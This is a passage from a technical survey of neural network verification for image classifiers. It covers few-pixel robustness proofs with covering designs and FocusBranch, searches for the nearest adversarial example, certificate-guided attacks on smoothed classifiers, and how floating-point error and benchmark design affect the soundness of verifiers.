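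A follow-up with the same main title suggests that solving each region exactly is worthwhile only up to a certain network size. In *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaced the linear programs with gradient steps and, when progress stalled, restarted from a slightly altered copy of the best point. One version also adapts its step length to the regions. If a full gradient step would change a neuron's input from z_i to z_i + Δz_i, the neuron switches after a fraction −z_i/Δz_i of the step. The smallest positive fraction gives the distance to the next region, and the method lengthens the step when a weak gradient would not move it far. As the networks grew, the gradient methods first matched the linear programs and then did better. The test networks had random weights and the task was to maximise their output, so this is only indirect evidence about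 attacks.

*Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) also keeps the gradient, but adds activation patterns to what it optimises. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it found adversarial examples for more images than PGD did in every test. The difference was largest on networks trained to resist attacks, where PGD's success rate on MNIST dropped from 96.78% to 4.92%.

### BaB-Attack in later verifiers

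Zhang and colleagues said in their 2022 conference slides that they had built BaB-Attack into α,β-CROWN. It is unclear how much the tool still relies on it. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team lists the work its verifier builds on, including β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, but not BaB-Attack. On smaller networks, the team uses a MIP solver with α-CROWN's neuron limits, which is close to the method that BaB-Attack outperformed in 2022. So there is no good reason to credit BaB-Attack with the tool's results in that competition.

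Other verifiers look for attacks in simpler ways. NNV, which came fifth in 2025, tests a fixed number of sample inputs and attempts a proof if none is an attack. The branch-and-bound verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) runs 40 steps of PGD before the search. During the search, it tests the points that produce its lower bounds and repeats a gradient attack with randomly chosen settings, stopping early when success looks unlikely.

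## Attacks that change only a few pixels

So far the attacker could change every pixel slightly. In a few-pixel attack, the attacker picks at most t pixels and gives them any valid values, from black to white, while all the others keep their original values. The perturbation set is

C = {x : x differs from x₀ in at most t pixels}.

The attacker now makes a discrete choice of which pixels to change, as well as a continuous choice of their new values. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, and *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) counts about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five of them. For each choice, the allowed inputs form a five-dimensional box, which a verifier can bound in the usual way. But at 1,000 boxes per second, bounding them all would take 77 years.

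### One proof for millions of choices

A verifier can avoid most of this work by bounding larger boxes. Suppose it proves that the margin stays positive whatever values a block of 50 pixels takes. That one proof rules out attacks on any five pixels in the block, so the verifier doesn't have to check the 2,118,760 possible choices separately.

The proof covers more than it needs to, because the box includes images where all 50 pixels change at once. Some of these may be misclassified even if no five-pixel attack exists, and then the bound is negative and the result is inconclusive. Proving a larger block safe rules out more choices of pixels, but is harder to do.

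To prove the whole image safe, the verifier needs a set of blocks that leaves out no choice of five pixels. Mathematicians call this a covering design: a collection of k-element blocks such that every t-element subset lies inside at least one of them. For example, take the four pixels {1, 3, 7, 8}, with k = 3 and t = 2. Three blocks cover all six pairs:

| Block | Pairs inside it |
|---|---|
| {1, 3, 7} | 1–3, 1–7, 3–7 |
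| {1, 3, 8} | 1–3, 1–8, 3–8 |
| {3, 7, 8} | 3–7, 3–8, 7–8 |

Two blocks would not be enough. Any two of them share a pair, so together they cover at most five.

There are 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels out of 784, and each choice gives a separate box to search. Using blocks of 50 pixels instead, at least 1.15 million boxes are needed to cover every choice. The actual number is higher because the blocks overlap.

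### Calzone and CoVerD

Calzone, a verifier from 2023, builds a complete search on covering designs. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, describe how it works:

1. Cover the image with blocks of k pixels and put them on a stack.
2. Take a block from the stack and bound its box with an ordinary verifier. If the bound is positive, drop the block.
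3. Otherwise, cover the block with smaller blocks and put those on the stack.
4. If an undecided block has only t pixels, solve it exactly as a MIP, which either finds an attack or excludes one.

Only the last step can return an attack. The minimiser of a larger block's bound usually changes more than t pixels, so it isn't in the perturbation set.

Calzone chooses the block sizes before the search starts. It samples random blocks of each size to estimate how often they are safe and how long a bound takes, then uses dynamic programming to find the sequence of sizes with the lowest expected time. In the four-pixel example, suppose every bound takes equally long and the three small blocks are all safe. Trying {1, 3, 7, 8} first takes one bound if it succeeds and four if it fails, while going straight to the small blocks takes three. Trying the large block first is therefore faster on average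 if it is safe more than one time in three.

Calzone usually finished within minutes, but the hardest five-pixel cases took hours. Its successor, CoVerD, uses better coverings based on finite geometries. The smallest example is the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven lines of three points each. The lines cover each of the 21 pairs of points exactly once.

Few images have exactly the number of pixels that such a geometry requires. CoVerD starts with a geometry that has more points than the image has pixels and ignores the extra ones. Removing one point from the Fano plane leaves four blocks of three pixels and three blocks of two, which still cover each remaining pair exactly once. A standard covering design doesn't allow blocks of different sizes, but a verifier can easily handle them. CoVerD also predicts the distribution of block sizes from a formula, so it can compare many candidate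 coverings without constructing them.

There are 15.6 billion ways to choose four pixels from a 784-pixel image. In one four-pixel example, CoVerD started with 292,561 blocks and made 659,326 verifier calls in 23.5 minutes. It usually made far fewer calls when an attack existed. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues found that CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone with four pixels and 5.1 times as fast with five.

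### A bound that counts the changed pixels

Calzone and CoVerD bound each block of pixels as a box, which treats the attacker as able to change every pixel in the block at once. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) replaces this with a bound that allows changes to only t pixels.

The few-pixel set is not convex. Halfway between an image with pixel 1 changed and an image with pixel 2 changed lies one with both changed. Bound propagation, however, only needs the minimum of a linear function, and this is the same over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the hull consists of all images with valid pixel values that satisfy

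(sum over all pixels of δ_i) ≤ t.

Here δ_i is the change in pixel i as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. If a pixel can range from −1 to 1 and moves from 0.7 to 0.3, then δ_i = 0.4/1.7, or about 0.24.

The verifier doesn't have to construct the hull. For a linear function w·x, it works out how far each pixel could lower the value, then adds up the t largest reductions:

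minimum = w·x₀ − (the t largest reductions).

In an example from the paper, three inputs each range from −1 to 1, their original values are (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and the attacker may change two of them. The function 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 7x₃ equals 3.95 at the original values. Changing only x₁, x₂ or x₃ can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively.

| Set used for the bound | Reductions subtracted | Lower bound |
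|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 | −12 |
| Limit on the sum of δ_i alone | 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 |
| Few-pixel set, or its hull | 3 + 11.55 | −10.6 |

This function is one neuron in a small network. Using the few-pixel set throughout raises the lower bound on the network's output from −1 to 0.05, which is enough to prove the property.

With many pixels, the set in the middle row has almost the same volume as the hull. Its bound is still surprisingly loose, because the attacker can use the whole budget on one pixel and push it far outside the valid range. In tests with more than four changed pixels, even the plain box gave better results.

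Without branching, the new bound is still weak. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested it on whole images with an attacker who could change only one pixel. On a fully connected digit classifier, it proved 94 of the 97 robust images safe. Four convolutional digit classifiers had just over 90 robust images each, and the bound proved between 0 and 57 of them safe, depending on the classifier. On three networks for clothing images and CIFAR-10 photographs, it proved none of the 219 robust images safe.

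It works much better on blocks. Adding it to CoVerD made the hardest robustness tests 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The combined version was sometimes slower, but only on tests that both versions finished within minutes.

### Focus sets and levels in FocusBranch

In CoVerD, all the changed pixels have to lie inside the block. FocusBranch, the verifier that Deng and colleagues built, relaxes this. Each of its subproblems, or nodes, has a focus set S of pixels and a level l. The rule is that

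at most t − l changed pixels may lie outside S.

If the attacker uses all t changes, at least l of them must be in S. For example, an image might have eight pixels, with t = 4 and a node where S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2. Changing pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 is allowed because 1 and 3 are in S, but changing 2, 4, 5 and 7 is not, because only 7 is in S.

FocusBranch splits a node in one of two ways, depending on the size of its focus set:

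- If S has more than l pixels, FocusBranch covers it with smaller focus sets, so that every choice of l pixels from S lies in one of them. The level stays the same. The node above splits into {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, all at level 2. Deng and colleagues call this super branching.
- If S has exactly l pixels, FocusBranch adds one more pixel and raises the level by one. The node {1, 3} at level 2 splits into {1, 3, 2}, {1, 3, 4} and so on, one for each of the other six pixels. This is concrete branching.

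The search can start at any level. The starting node's focus set is empty at level 0 and contains every pixel at higher levels, and in both cases the node describes the whole perturbation set. Starting at level t gives the same search as CoVerD with the few-pixel bound, because every changed pixel must then be in the focus set.

A safe node at a low level can rule out far more pixel combinations than a safe block. With 784 pixels and t = 5, proving the node {1, 3} safe at level 2 rules out all 79 million ways to choose the other three pixels. There are 306,936 pairs, so if they were all safe, the proof would need about a quarter as many bounds as a covering with blocks of 50. But these nodes are harder to prove safe, because three of the changes can be anywhere in the image.

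A safe pair can also rule out nodes that come from pairs that failed. For example, the node {1, 3, 5} comes from the pairs 1–3, 1–5 and 3–5, and FocusBranch drops it if any of them is safe.

### Bounding a node

The bound on a node follows the same idea as the few-pixel bound. FocusBranch first takes the l largest reductions inside S, then the t − l largest among all the remaining pixels, both inside and outside S. Suppose the linear bound on the margin is 25 at the original image, and each pixel can lower it by this much:

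| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reduction | 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

With four changes anywhere, the worst choice is pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6, and the bound is 25 − 28 = −3. In the node with S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2, at least two changes must come from S. The worst choice is then pixels 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the bound is 25 − 22 = 3. This bound is positive, so the node is safe, which rules out 53 of the 70 ways to choose four pixels.

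FocusBranch uses the same rule to compute the limits on every hidden neuron, so in a real network, a smaller node usually has tighter ReLU approximations as well.

### Choosing a plan and finishing with a MIP

Before searching, FocusBranch samples nodes of different sizes at every level. It uses these samples to estimate how often nodes are safe and how long bounding them takes, as Calzone does for blocks. It then predicts the total time for each starting level, including any concrete branching that follows, and picks the fastest plan. If even that plan would take more than twice the time limit, it gives up immediately and counts the image as timed out.

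The search ends at level t, where each node has exactly t pixels. If the bound on such a node is not positive, FocusBranch can't split it further and passes it to a MIP solver. With only t pixels free, the solver either finds values for them that fool the network or proves that none exist. This makes the method complete, given enough time.

Of the 2,799 proofs across all tests, 92.6% didn't use the solver. A MIP solver given the whole problem from the start proved 1,245 instances on fully connected networks, compared with 1,599 for FocusBranch. It proved none on convolutional networks.

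### Results at five pixels

Deng and colleagues tested 11 networks that classify images of digits and clothing, with five changed pixels and a limit of 30 minutes per image. They first removed every misclassified image and every image with a known attack, which left 740 candidates.

| Networks | Candidates | FocusBranch | CoVerD with few-pixel bound | CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 421 | 367 (87.2%) | 179 (42.5%) | 1 |
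| Convolutional | 319 | 274 (85.9%) | 196 (61.4%) | 99 |

FocusBranch's proofs took 75 seconds on average for the fully connected networks and 151 for the convolutional ones. With four pixels, FocusBranch proved 98.8% of candidates, but with six it proved 57%.

The gain on fully connected networks seems to come from the new search. Deng and colleagues tested this by rerunning the two stronger tools on one graphics processor without parallel work, mostly with five and six pixels. FocusBranch still proved 292 instances on these networks, while CoVerD with the few-pixel bound proved 197. Both kinds of branching contributed. On one network, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 candidates with both, 49 with concrete branching alone, and 56 with super branching alone.

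On convolutional networks, the same test gave 140 proofs for FocusBranch and 155 for CoVerD. FocusBranch almost always started at level t on these networks, which makes it nearly the same method as CoVerD, so its lead in the main results comes mostly from bounding many nodes at once. Low levels work badly because each neuron in the early layers depends on only a small patch of the image. If a node leaves even one change free to fall anywhere, each neuron's bound must cover the case where that change falls on the worst pixel in its patch.

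The choice of networks also favours the verifiers. Five of the six fully connected networks had been trained to resist few-pixel changes, which makes them easier to verify. On the sixth, FocusBranch proved 69% of the candidates, compared with 13% for CoVerD with the few-pixel bound. The relative gain was larger than on the other five, but the success rate was lower.

### Why FocusBranch is slow to find attacks

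These results concern proofs of safety, and Deng and colleagues state that they did not optimise FocusBranch for finding adversarial examples quickly. They first ran σ-zero, a gradient-based attack that tries to change as few input values as possible, and skipped the images where it succeeded. For the one CIFAR-10 network, they used attacks reported in earlier work instead. The MIP solver found some attacks during the search, including on images that FocusBranch had proved safe against changes to one fewer pixel, but the study doesn't measure how quickly it found them.

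The main delay comes from the breadth-first order. FocusBranch collects all the undecided nodes at one level so that it can split and bound them in large batches on graphics processors. This speeds up proofs, but only the MIP solver can return an attack, and it doesn't run until the search reaches the final level. Calzone uses a stack, so it reaches small blocks much earlier.

The minimiser of the few-pixel bound changes at most t pixels, so it is always an input the attacker could choose, unlike the minimiser of a large box. Running the network on it at each node would test one candidate attack with little extra computation, as other verifiers do for max-norm attacks, and could shorten the search. FocusBranch's published algorithm does not include this step.

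## Searching for the nearest adversarial example

If distance is measured by the number of changed pixels, it is a whole number, so a search for the nearest adversarial example can raise the limit one pixel at a time. Max-norm and Euclidean distances can take any value, so the search has to narrow an upper and a lower bound instead. Once it finds an adversarial example at distance d, it can ignore everything farther away. A proof that the ball of radius r around the input contains no adversarial examples rules out everything nearer. The distance to the nearest one is therefore between r and d, and the search can stop once that gap is small enough.

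### Bisection on the radius

Take the two-neuron network with constant 1.9:

f = 1.9 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Within max-norm distance ε of the origin, the lowest margin is 1.9 − 2ε, so the attacks begin at 0.95. Suppose we don't know this. We do know that (1, 0) is an attack with a margin of −0.1, so d = 1. The linear bound over the ball is 1.9 − 3ε, which proves a radius of 0.63 safe without a split, so r = 0.63. Bisection then runs a complete verifier at the midpoint of the shell, over and over:

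| Radius tested | Lowest margin | Result | Remaining shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.815 | 0.270 | proof | 0.815 to 1 |
| 0.908 | 0.085 | proof | 0.908 to 1 |
| 0.954 | −0.008 | attack | 0.908 to 0.954 |
| 0.931 | 0.039 | proof | 0.931 to 0.954 |

Four queries reduce the width from 0.37 to 0.023, and five more would bring it below 0.001.

A little extra work on the attack can replace most of these queries. On the line from (1, 0) to the origin, the margin is 1.9 − 2x₁. Moving the adversarial example back along this line until it almost stops working lowers d to 0.95 after a few runs of the network. One proof at radius 0.949 then completes the search to within about 0.001. However, the verifier's bounds have to be almost exact, because the lowest margin at that radius is only 0.002.

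Queries near the boundary are slow in practice too. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small digit classifiers at radii 0.02 apart, then 0.002 apart near the point where attacks begin. Of the 798 queries, 474 reached the one-hour limit, and these timeouts were especially common around that point. The tests used SYMPHONY, an open-source MIP solver, and a modern verifier would probably time out less often.

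The main question was whether the solver could reuse its work from an earlier query. As with learned conflicts, the solver's earlier results are guaranteed to stay valid only if the radius shrinks. SYMPHONY stores each branch's bound as a formula that includes the radius, so it can check the branch at a new radius without starting again.

Reusing the search tree between two safe radii reduced the average time on the three networks from 538 to 16 seconds, from 730 to 83 and from 503 to 21. Between two radii that both contained attacks, reuse was slower in 116 of 120 cases, and the average time rose from 142 to 731 seconds. Bosman and colleagues caution that these queries were already short and that SYMPHONY has no specialised method for finding attacks. For bisection, the results suggest reusing the search tree to raise r and running ordinary attacks to lower d.

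In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used bisection to measure how close a standard attack comes to the minimum. They set r to zero and used the Carlini–Wagner attack to set d, then ran Reluplex until the shell was thinner than 0.001. The test covered ten digits with nine target classes each, on a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons.

With a max-norm limit, the search finished in 38 of the 90 cases. In those, the average distance to the adversarial example fell from 0.042 to 0.038. The average improvement was about 12%, but in many cases the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. Gradient descent had often started in the wrong direction and settled in a worse local minimum. A small first step towards the true nearest example fixed this, while random first steps didn't help much.

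Exact distances also let Carlini and colleagues test a defence without relying on any particular attack. Training the same network against PGD raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165 on the 35 cases where the search finished for both versions, but in seven of them the nearest adversarial example was closer after training.

### Minimum distance as a mixed-integer program

Instead of asking a series of yes-or-no questions, a solver can treat the radius as another unknown. Tjeng and colleagues write the problem as

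minimise ε
subject to |x_j − x₀_j| ≤ ε for every coordinate j, and f(x) ≤ 0,

together with the usual MIP constraints for the ReLUs. The new variable ε is continuous, so the problem has no more yes-or-no choices than before. To minimise the sum of all pixel changes, the solver needs one extra continuous variable per pixel. Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic, which requires a solver that can handle such problems.

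The solver narrows the shell within a single search tree. In each branch, it relaxes the yes-or-no variables to get a lower bound on the distance to any attack there. The smallest bound over the open branches is r, and the distance to the nearest attack found so far is d. The solver drops a branch once its bound reaches d.

For the one-input network f = 1 + 0.5x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1, the search needs only one split, on whether the ReLU is off or on. Before the split, the linear lower bound on the margin is −0.5x, which is zero at the starting point x = 0, so r = 0. If the ReLU is off, an attack requires x ≤ −2, which is outside the allowed range. If it is on, an attack requires x ≥ 6/7, so the nearest attack is at x = 6/7.

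Knowing an attack in advance can make even that split unnecessary. If we have already found the attack at x = 0.9, we can restrict x to between −0.9 and 0.9. The ReLU's upper line then moves down, and the bound becomes

f(x) ≥ 0.2 − 0.389x,

which is positive for every x below 0.514. The attack has raised r from 0 to 0.514. In the remaining range, from 0.514 to 0.9, the ReLU is always on, so the margin is exactly 3 − 3.5x and the answer follows directly.

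Without a limit on distance, the inputs can range widely and the relaxation is loose. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports that unbounded inputs made minimum-distance problems considerably harder than searches within a fixed distance, and that only the smaller digit classifiers were manageable.

On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues computed exact max-norm distances 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex, although the Reluplex times came from another study. They also found that the best radius incomplete verifiers could prove was less than half of the exact distance. In the test above, the Carlini–Wagner attack came within about 12% of the exact distance on average. The networks differ, but these results suggest that much of the shell's width came from weak proofs.

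Salman and colleagues measured the shell on larger digit networks, using PGD for d and convex relaxations for r. They found that d was 1.5 to 5 times r on networks trained normally or against PGD, and less than 1.5 times r on networks trained to be easy to verify. They could test only ten images per dataset, and branch-and-bound verifiers have improved greatly since the 2019 study.

Exact distances also show which attacks PGD misses. Tjeng and colleagues grouped vulnerable digits by the distance to their nearest adversarial example and ran PGD once on each from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest example was close, but its success rate dropped sharply as that distance approached the limit ε. When the nearest example is just inside the limit, the ball contains few adversarial points, so fewer starting points lead to one. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network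 could therefore look robust under PGD if most of its adversarial examples lay just inside the tested limit.

### Walking outwards through the linear regions

GeoCert, from Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, starts in the linear region that contains the original input and works outwards. Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat walls, and crossing a wall normally switches exactly one ReLU. Other walls lie on the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. The method works as follows:

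1. Compute the distance from x₀ to every wall of the starting region and put the walls in a queue, nearest first.
2. Take the nearest wall from the queue.
3. If it lies on the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the minimum.
4. Otherwise, enter the region on the other side, add that region's walls to the queue and return to step 2.

The search takes walls from the queue in order of distance, so the distance to the latest wall is always a valid r. The distance to the nearest decision-boundary wall found so far is d.

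In the one-input network, the first wall is at x = 0.5, where the ReLU switches on. When the search takes this wall from the queue, it has proved that no attack lies within 0.5 of the input. The region beyond the wall contains the decision boundary at 6/7. The search takes that boundary from the queue next and ends there.

Computing the distance to a wall takes a linear program for the max norm and a quadratic program for Euclidean distance. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, a region could have thousands of walls, so GeoCert uses a known attack to limit the search to a ball of radius d. A quick test rules out walls that lie entirely outside this ball, and tighter neuron limits show that some ReLUs can't switch inside it.

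Jordan and colleagues also reduce the number of regions by using a limit L on how fast the margin can fall. A point with margin g must be at least g/L away from any attack, so they order the walls by

distance from x₀ + g/L,

taking the lowest value of this sum on each wall. In the one-input network, L is 3.5 and the margin at x₀ is 1, so r starts at 0.286 instead of zero. At the first wall, the sum is 0.5 + 1.25/3.5, which is already the exact answer.

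On two tiny networks that tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, GeoCert and a MIP solver found the same exact distances, but the MIP solver was always faster. With 40 hidden neurons and a max-norm limit, the solver averaged 0.7 seconds and GeoCert averaged 4.0. In a second test, on a network that neither method could finish in five minutes, GeoCert proved a larger radius safe in every case. This comparison favoured GeoCert because the MIP solver tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. A gap such as 2.0 for the solver against 2.25 for GeoCert may exist only because the solver tested no radius between 2 and 4.

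For a set of example digits, GeoCert's nearest adversarial examples were on average 31.6% closer than Carlini–Wagner's in Euclidean distance. But GeoCert has to visit every region that the final ball touches, unless the limit on the margin's slope rules some out. For example, in the ten-input network from the discussion of BaB-Attack, all the ReLUs switch when their inputs reach 0.9, and the nearest attack is at max-norm distance 0.997. If GeoCert ordered regions by distance alone, it would enter all 1,024 before it reached the attack.

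### Using certificates to choose the step length

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, use proven-safe balls inside a gradient attack, without a search tree. Most of their certificates come from randomised smoothing, which certifies a modified classifier instead of the original network. The modified classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the top class wins at least a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up wins at most p₂, the answer can't change within Euclidean distance

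r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1 give a radius of 0.64.

The classifier estimates p₁ and p₂ from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Cullen and colleagues set the allowed error rate of these estimates at 0.5%. The bounds in the earlier sections do not have this sampling error.

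Suppose the attack is at the point x_i, which still has the original class and a certified radius r_i. No step shorter than r_i can change the class, so the attack takes a slightly longer one:

x_{i+1} = x_i − (1 + δ) · r_i · g/‖g‖.

Here g is the gradient of the gap between the top two vote shares, and δ is a small number such as 0.05. A projection keeps the result within valid pixel values. The full method also stores the certified balls around earlier points and lengthens the step until the new point lies outside all of them.

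The step length adapts to the remaining distance. If the certified radius is always half the distance to the boundary and the direction is right, each step with δ = 0.05 covers 52.5% of the remaining distance. Starting from 1, that distance falls to 0.475, then 0.226, then 0.107. A minimum step length eventually carries the attack across the boundary. Steps also have a maximum length, and when it is shorter than the certified radius, the step cannot reach an adversarial example.

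Once the attack has found an adversarial example, the certificates help in the opposite way. A certificate around the example guarantees that every point within r_i gets the same wrong answer. The attack can therefore move almost that far back towards the original image without losing its success:

x_{i+1} = x_i + (1 − δ) · r_i · (x₀ − x_i)/‖x₀ − x_i‖.

Each such step lowers d. This stage keeps the first wrong class it finds, so it can miss a closer example of another class. It also relies on adversarial examples that can have certificates of their own. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) had already showed that such examples exist, using large changes to the image.

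The experiments compared the attack with PGD, Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack and DeepFool, another gradient method that looks for small changes. All of them attacked the smoothed classifiers, which used an 18-layer residual network. Cullen and colleagues tuned the first three methods in the list below, including their own, for small changes at a success rate of at least 90%, or for the highest success rate if 90% was out of reach:

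- their certificate-based attack;
- PGD;
- Carlini–Wagner.

PGD was the closest competitor. Each cell gives the result for the certificate-based attack first and PGD second.

| Images and noise level | Success rate | Median distance | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 0.5 | 90%, 91% | 2.02, 2.17 | 0.3 s, 2.0 s |
| MNIST, σ = 1 | 97%, 99% | 2.23, 2.62 | 1.2 s, 2.0 s |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 91%, 92% | 0.83, 0.92 | 0.5 s, 2.2 s |
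| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 96%, 99% | 1.26, 1.46 | 0.9 s, 2.2 s |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 63%, 82% | 1.14, 2.05 | 4.5 s, 51.5 s |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 52%, 91% | 1.43, 3.42 | 5.2 s, 50.5 s |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two attacks have similar success rates, and the certificate-based attack's median distance is 7% to 15% shorter than PGD's. On ImageNet, a collection of large photographs, it is 44% to 58% shorter, but the medians include only successful attacks, and PGD succeeded on many more ImageNet images. Those extra images probably needed larger changes, which raised PGD's median, so the ImageNet figures exaggerate the advantage.

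On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the median adversarial example was 56% farther away than the certified radius, compared with 72% for PGD, so even the better attack left a fairly wide gap between the certified radius and the examples it found.

The certificates may not have caused the improvement. PGD, as tested, had no second stage to pull its examples back towards the original image, and a simple line search might have reduced the difference. Carlini–Wagner's median distances were 2.4 to 29 times those of the new attack. This is surprisingly poor, since Carlini–Wagner came close to the minimum distance on ordinary networks, and it may have been badly tuned for smoothed ones. In another test, the new attack sometimes still did better than the alternatives when it overestimated σ by 50%. The radii it used were then too large to be valid certificates, which suggests that a rough estimate of the right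 step length is enough.

### Do published certificates help attackers?

Cullen and colleagues conclude that publishing certificates can reduce security. They recommend releasing only the predicted class and keeping both the certificate and the vote shares secret, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate the certified radius.

The attack never breaks a certificate. Every example it finds lies outside the certified ball around the original image, where the certificate guarantees nothing, and the researchers acknowledge this. Their main experiments assume an attacker who has the model's gradients and knows the noise level σ. Such an attacker can collect the model's votes on noisy copies of an image and compute the certificates on their own, so keeping the certificates secret would not stop the attack.

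The warning applies more strongly when the attacker can only query the model, because vote shares and radii then reveal how close an input is to the boundary, which the predicted class alone does not. Cullen and colleagues expect attacks to be harder when certificates are kept secret, but they leave testing this to future work. Their results are good evidence that certificates can guide an attack, but much weaker evidence that publishing them gives attackers information they didn't already have.

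### Why volume is a poor measure of progress

It is tempting to measure a proof by the share of the perturbation set that it rules out. A digit image has 784 pixels. If a max-norm ball has 0.9 times the radius of a larger one, its share of the larger ball's volume is

0.9⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻³⁶.

Proving that there are no adversarial examples within 90% of the distance to the best known attack therefore removes almost none of the volume to be searched. Removing half of it would require a proof out to 99.9% of that distance. A random starting point for PGD practically never falls inside the 90% ball, so excluding that ball doesn't improve the odds that a random restart finds a closer attack.

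Excluding the inner ball doesn't tighten a verifier's linear bounds either. A linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, and the corners of the outer box all lie outside the inner one, so the minimum over the shell is the same as the minimum over the whole box.

Volume is also a misleading measure of how much a closer attack helps. An attack 10% closer than the last one reduces the ball left to search to 10⁻³⁶ of its former volume, but it doesn't make the search 10³⁶ times easier. The range of each neuron in the first layer shrinks by 10%, which makes the triangles smaller and may stabilise some neurons.

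A certified ball is useful for its radius. If the best attack so far is at distance 1.1 and a proof rules out adversarial examples within distance 1, a better attack can shorten the distance by at most about 9%, even if the proof has removed little of the search volume.

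## How reliable the verdicts are and how large a network they reach

A proven-safe region is only as reliable as the program that proved it. Running the network once confirms a reported attack, but no quick test confirms a proof of safety, which combines results for thousands or even billions of regions. If the verifier prunes a region by mistake, the search never returns to it, so the verifier can report that no attack exists when that region contains one.

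Some techniques that speed up the search can spread errors. In the basic loop, one wrong bound makes the verifier miss any attacks in one region. If the verifier turns that region into a cut and then shortens the cut, it also excludes inputs in other branches, and reusing a stored conflict can repeat the error in later queries. A wrong attack candidate is much less harmful because running the network on it reveals the mistake.

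### Rounding errors

The guarantees in the earlier sections assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The 32-bit numbers that graphics processors commonly use hold about seven significant digits.

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and computes its margin as

f(x) = 0.5 − [(10⁸ + x) − 10⁸].

In exact arithmetic the margin is 0.5 − x, so every x above 0.5 is an attack. But near 10⁸, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + x rounds to 10⁸ and the computed margin is 0.5 for every x. A verifier that uses 32-bit numbers would prune the whole interval. Running the network at x = 1 with 32-bit numbers also gives 0.5, but the result is −0.5 with 64-bit numbers, or with 32-bit numbers if the program cancels the two large terms before adding x. Whether this network has an attack therefore depends on the precision and the order of operations.

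Ordinary networks rarely mix numbers of such different sizes, so their rounding errors are much smaller and matter mainly where the margin is close to zero. But someone who supplies a network for verification could deliberately build in such numbers.

Rounding can also make a region look empty when it isn't. Before clipping, Zhou and colleagues test whether any point in the box satisfies the constraint g·x + h ≤ 0. If the smallest value of g·x + h over the box is above zero, no point does, and the verifier can drop the subproblem. For example, if x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1 and the constraint is 2 − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, only the corner (1, 1) satisfies it, and the smallest value is exactly zero. An upward error of 0.0000001 would make the verifier discard that corner, along with any attack there.

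Verifiers usually guard against rounding error by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT's developers say their verifier is sound under floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor, but they don't say this of its faster graphics-processor mode. Ladner and colleagues point out that a network running on a computer may not compute exactly the function that many verifiers assume.

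### Tests with known answers

Most benchmarks cannot expose a false proof. If one verifier reports that an input is safe and no other tool finds an attack, nobody knows whether the proof is right.

SoundnessBench, which exposed 18 false proofs by CORA in 2025, builds adversarial examples into its instances in advance. It uses standard layers that most verifiers support, so a tool should handle them correctly. The 2026 version has 60 instances and adds a residual network. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, so that tool's perfect score in 2025 is weaker evidence than a perfect score on another team's benchmark.

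A second benchmark, SAT ReLU, includes both safe and attackable problems. Each one is a logic formula with a known answer, rewritten as a network. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", a single neuron is enough:

ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂).

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output has to rule out fractions. One way is to add up

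ReLU(x_i) − ReLU(2x_i − 1)

over all the inputs, which gives zero only if each input is exactly 0 or 1. An "attack" is then an input where the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0, and it exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

Fifty of the 100 formulas have a solution. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly in 2025. SobolBox found 10 attacks and gave 33 wrong answers. It samples inputs, improves the most promising ones to look for a violation, and reports "safe" if it finds none, a method its developer describes as unsound.

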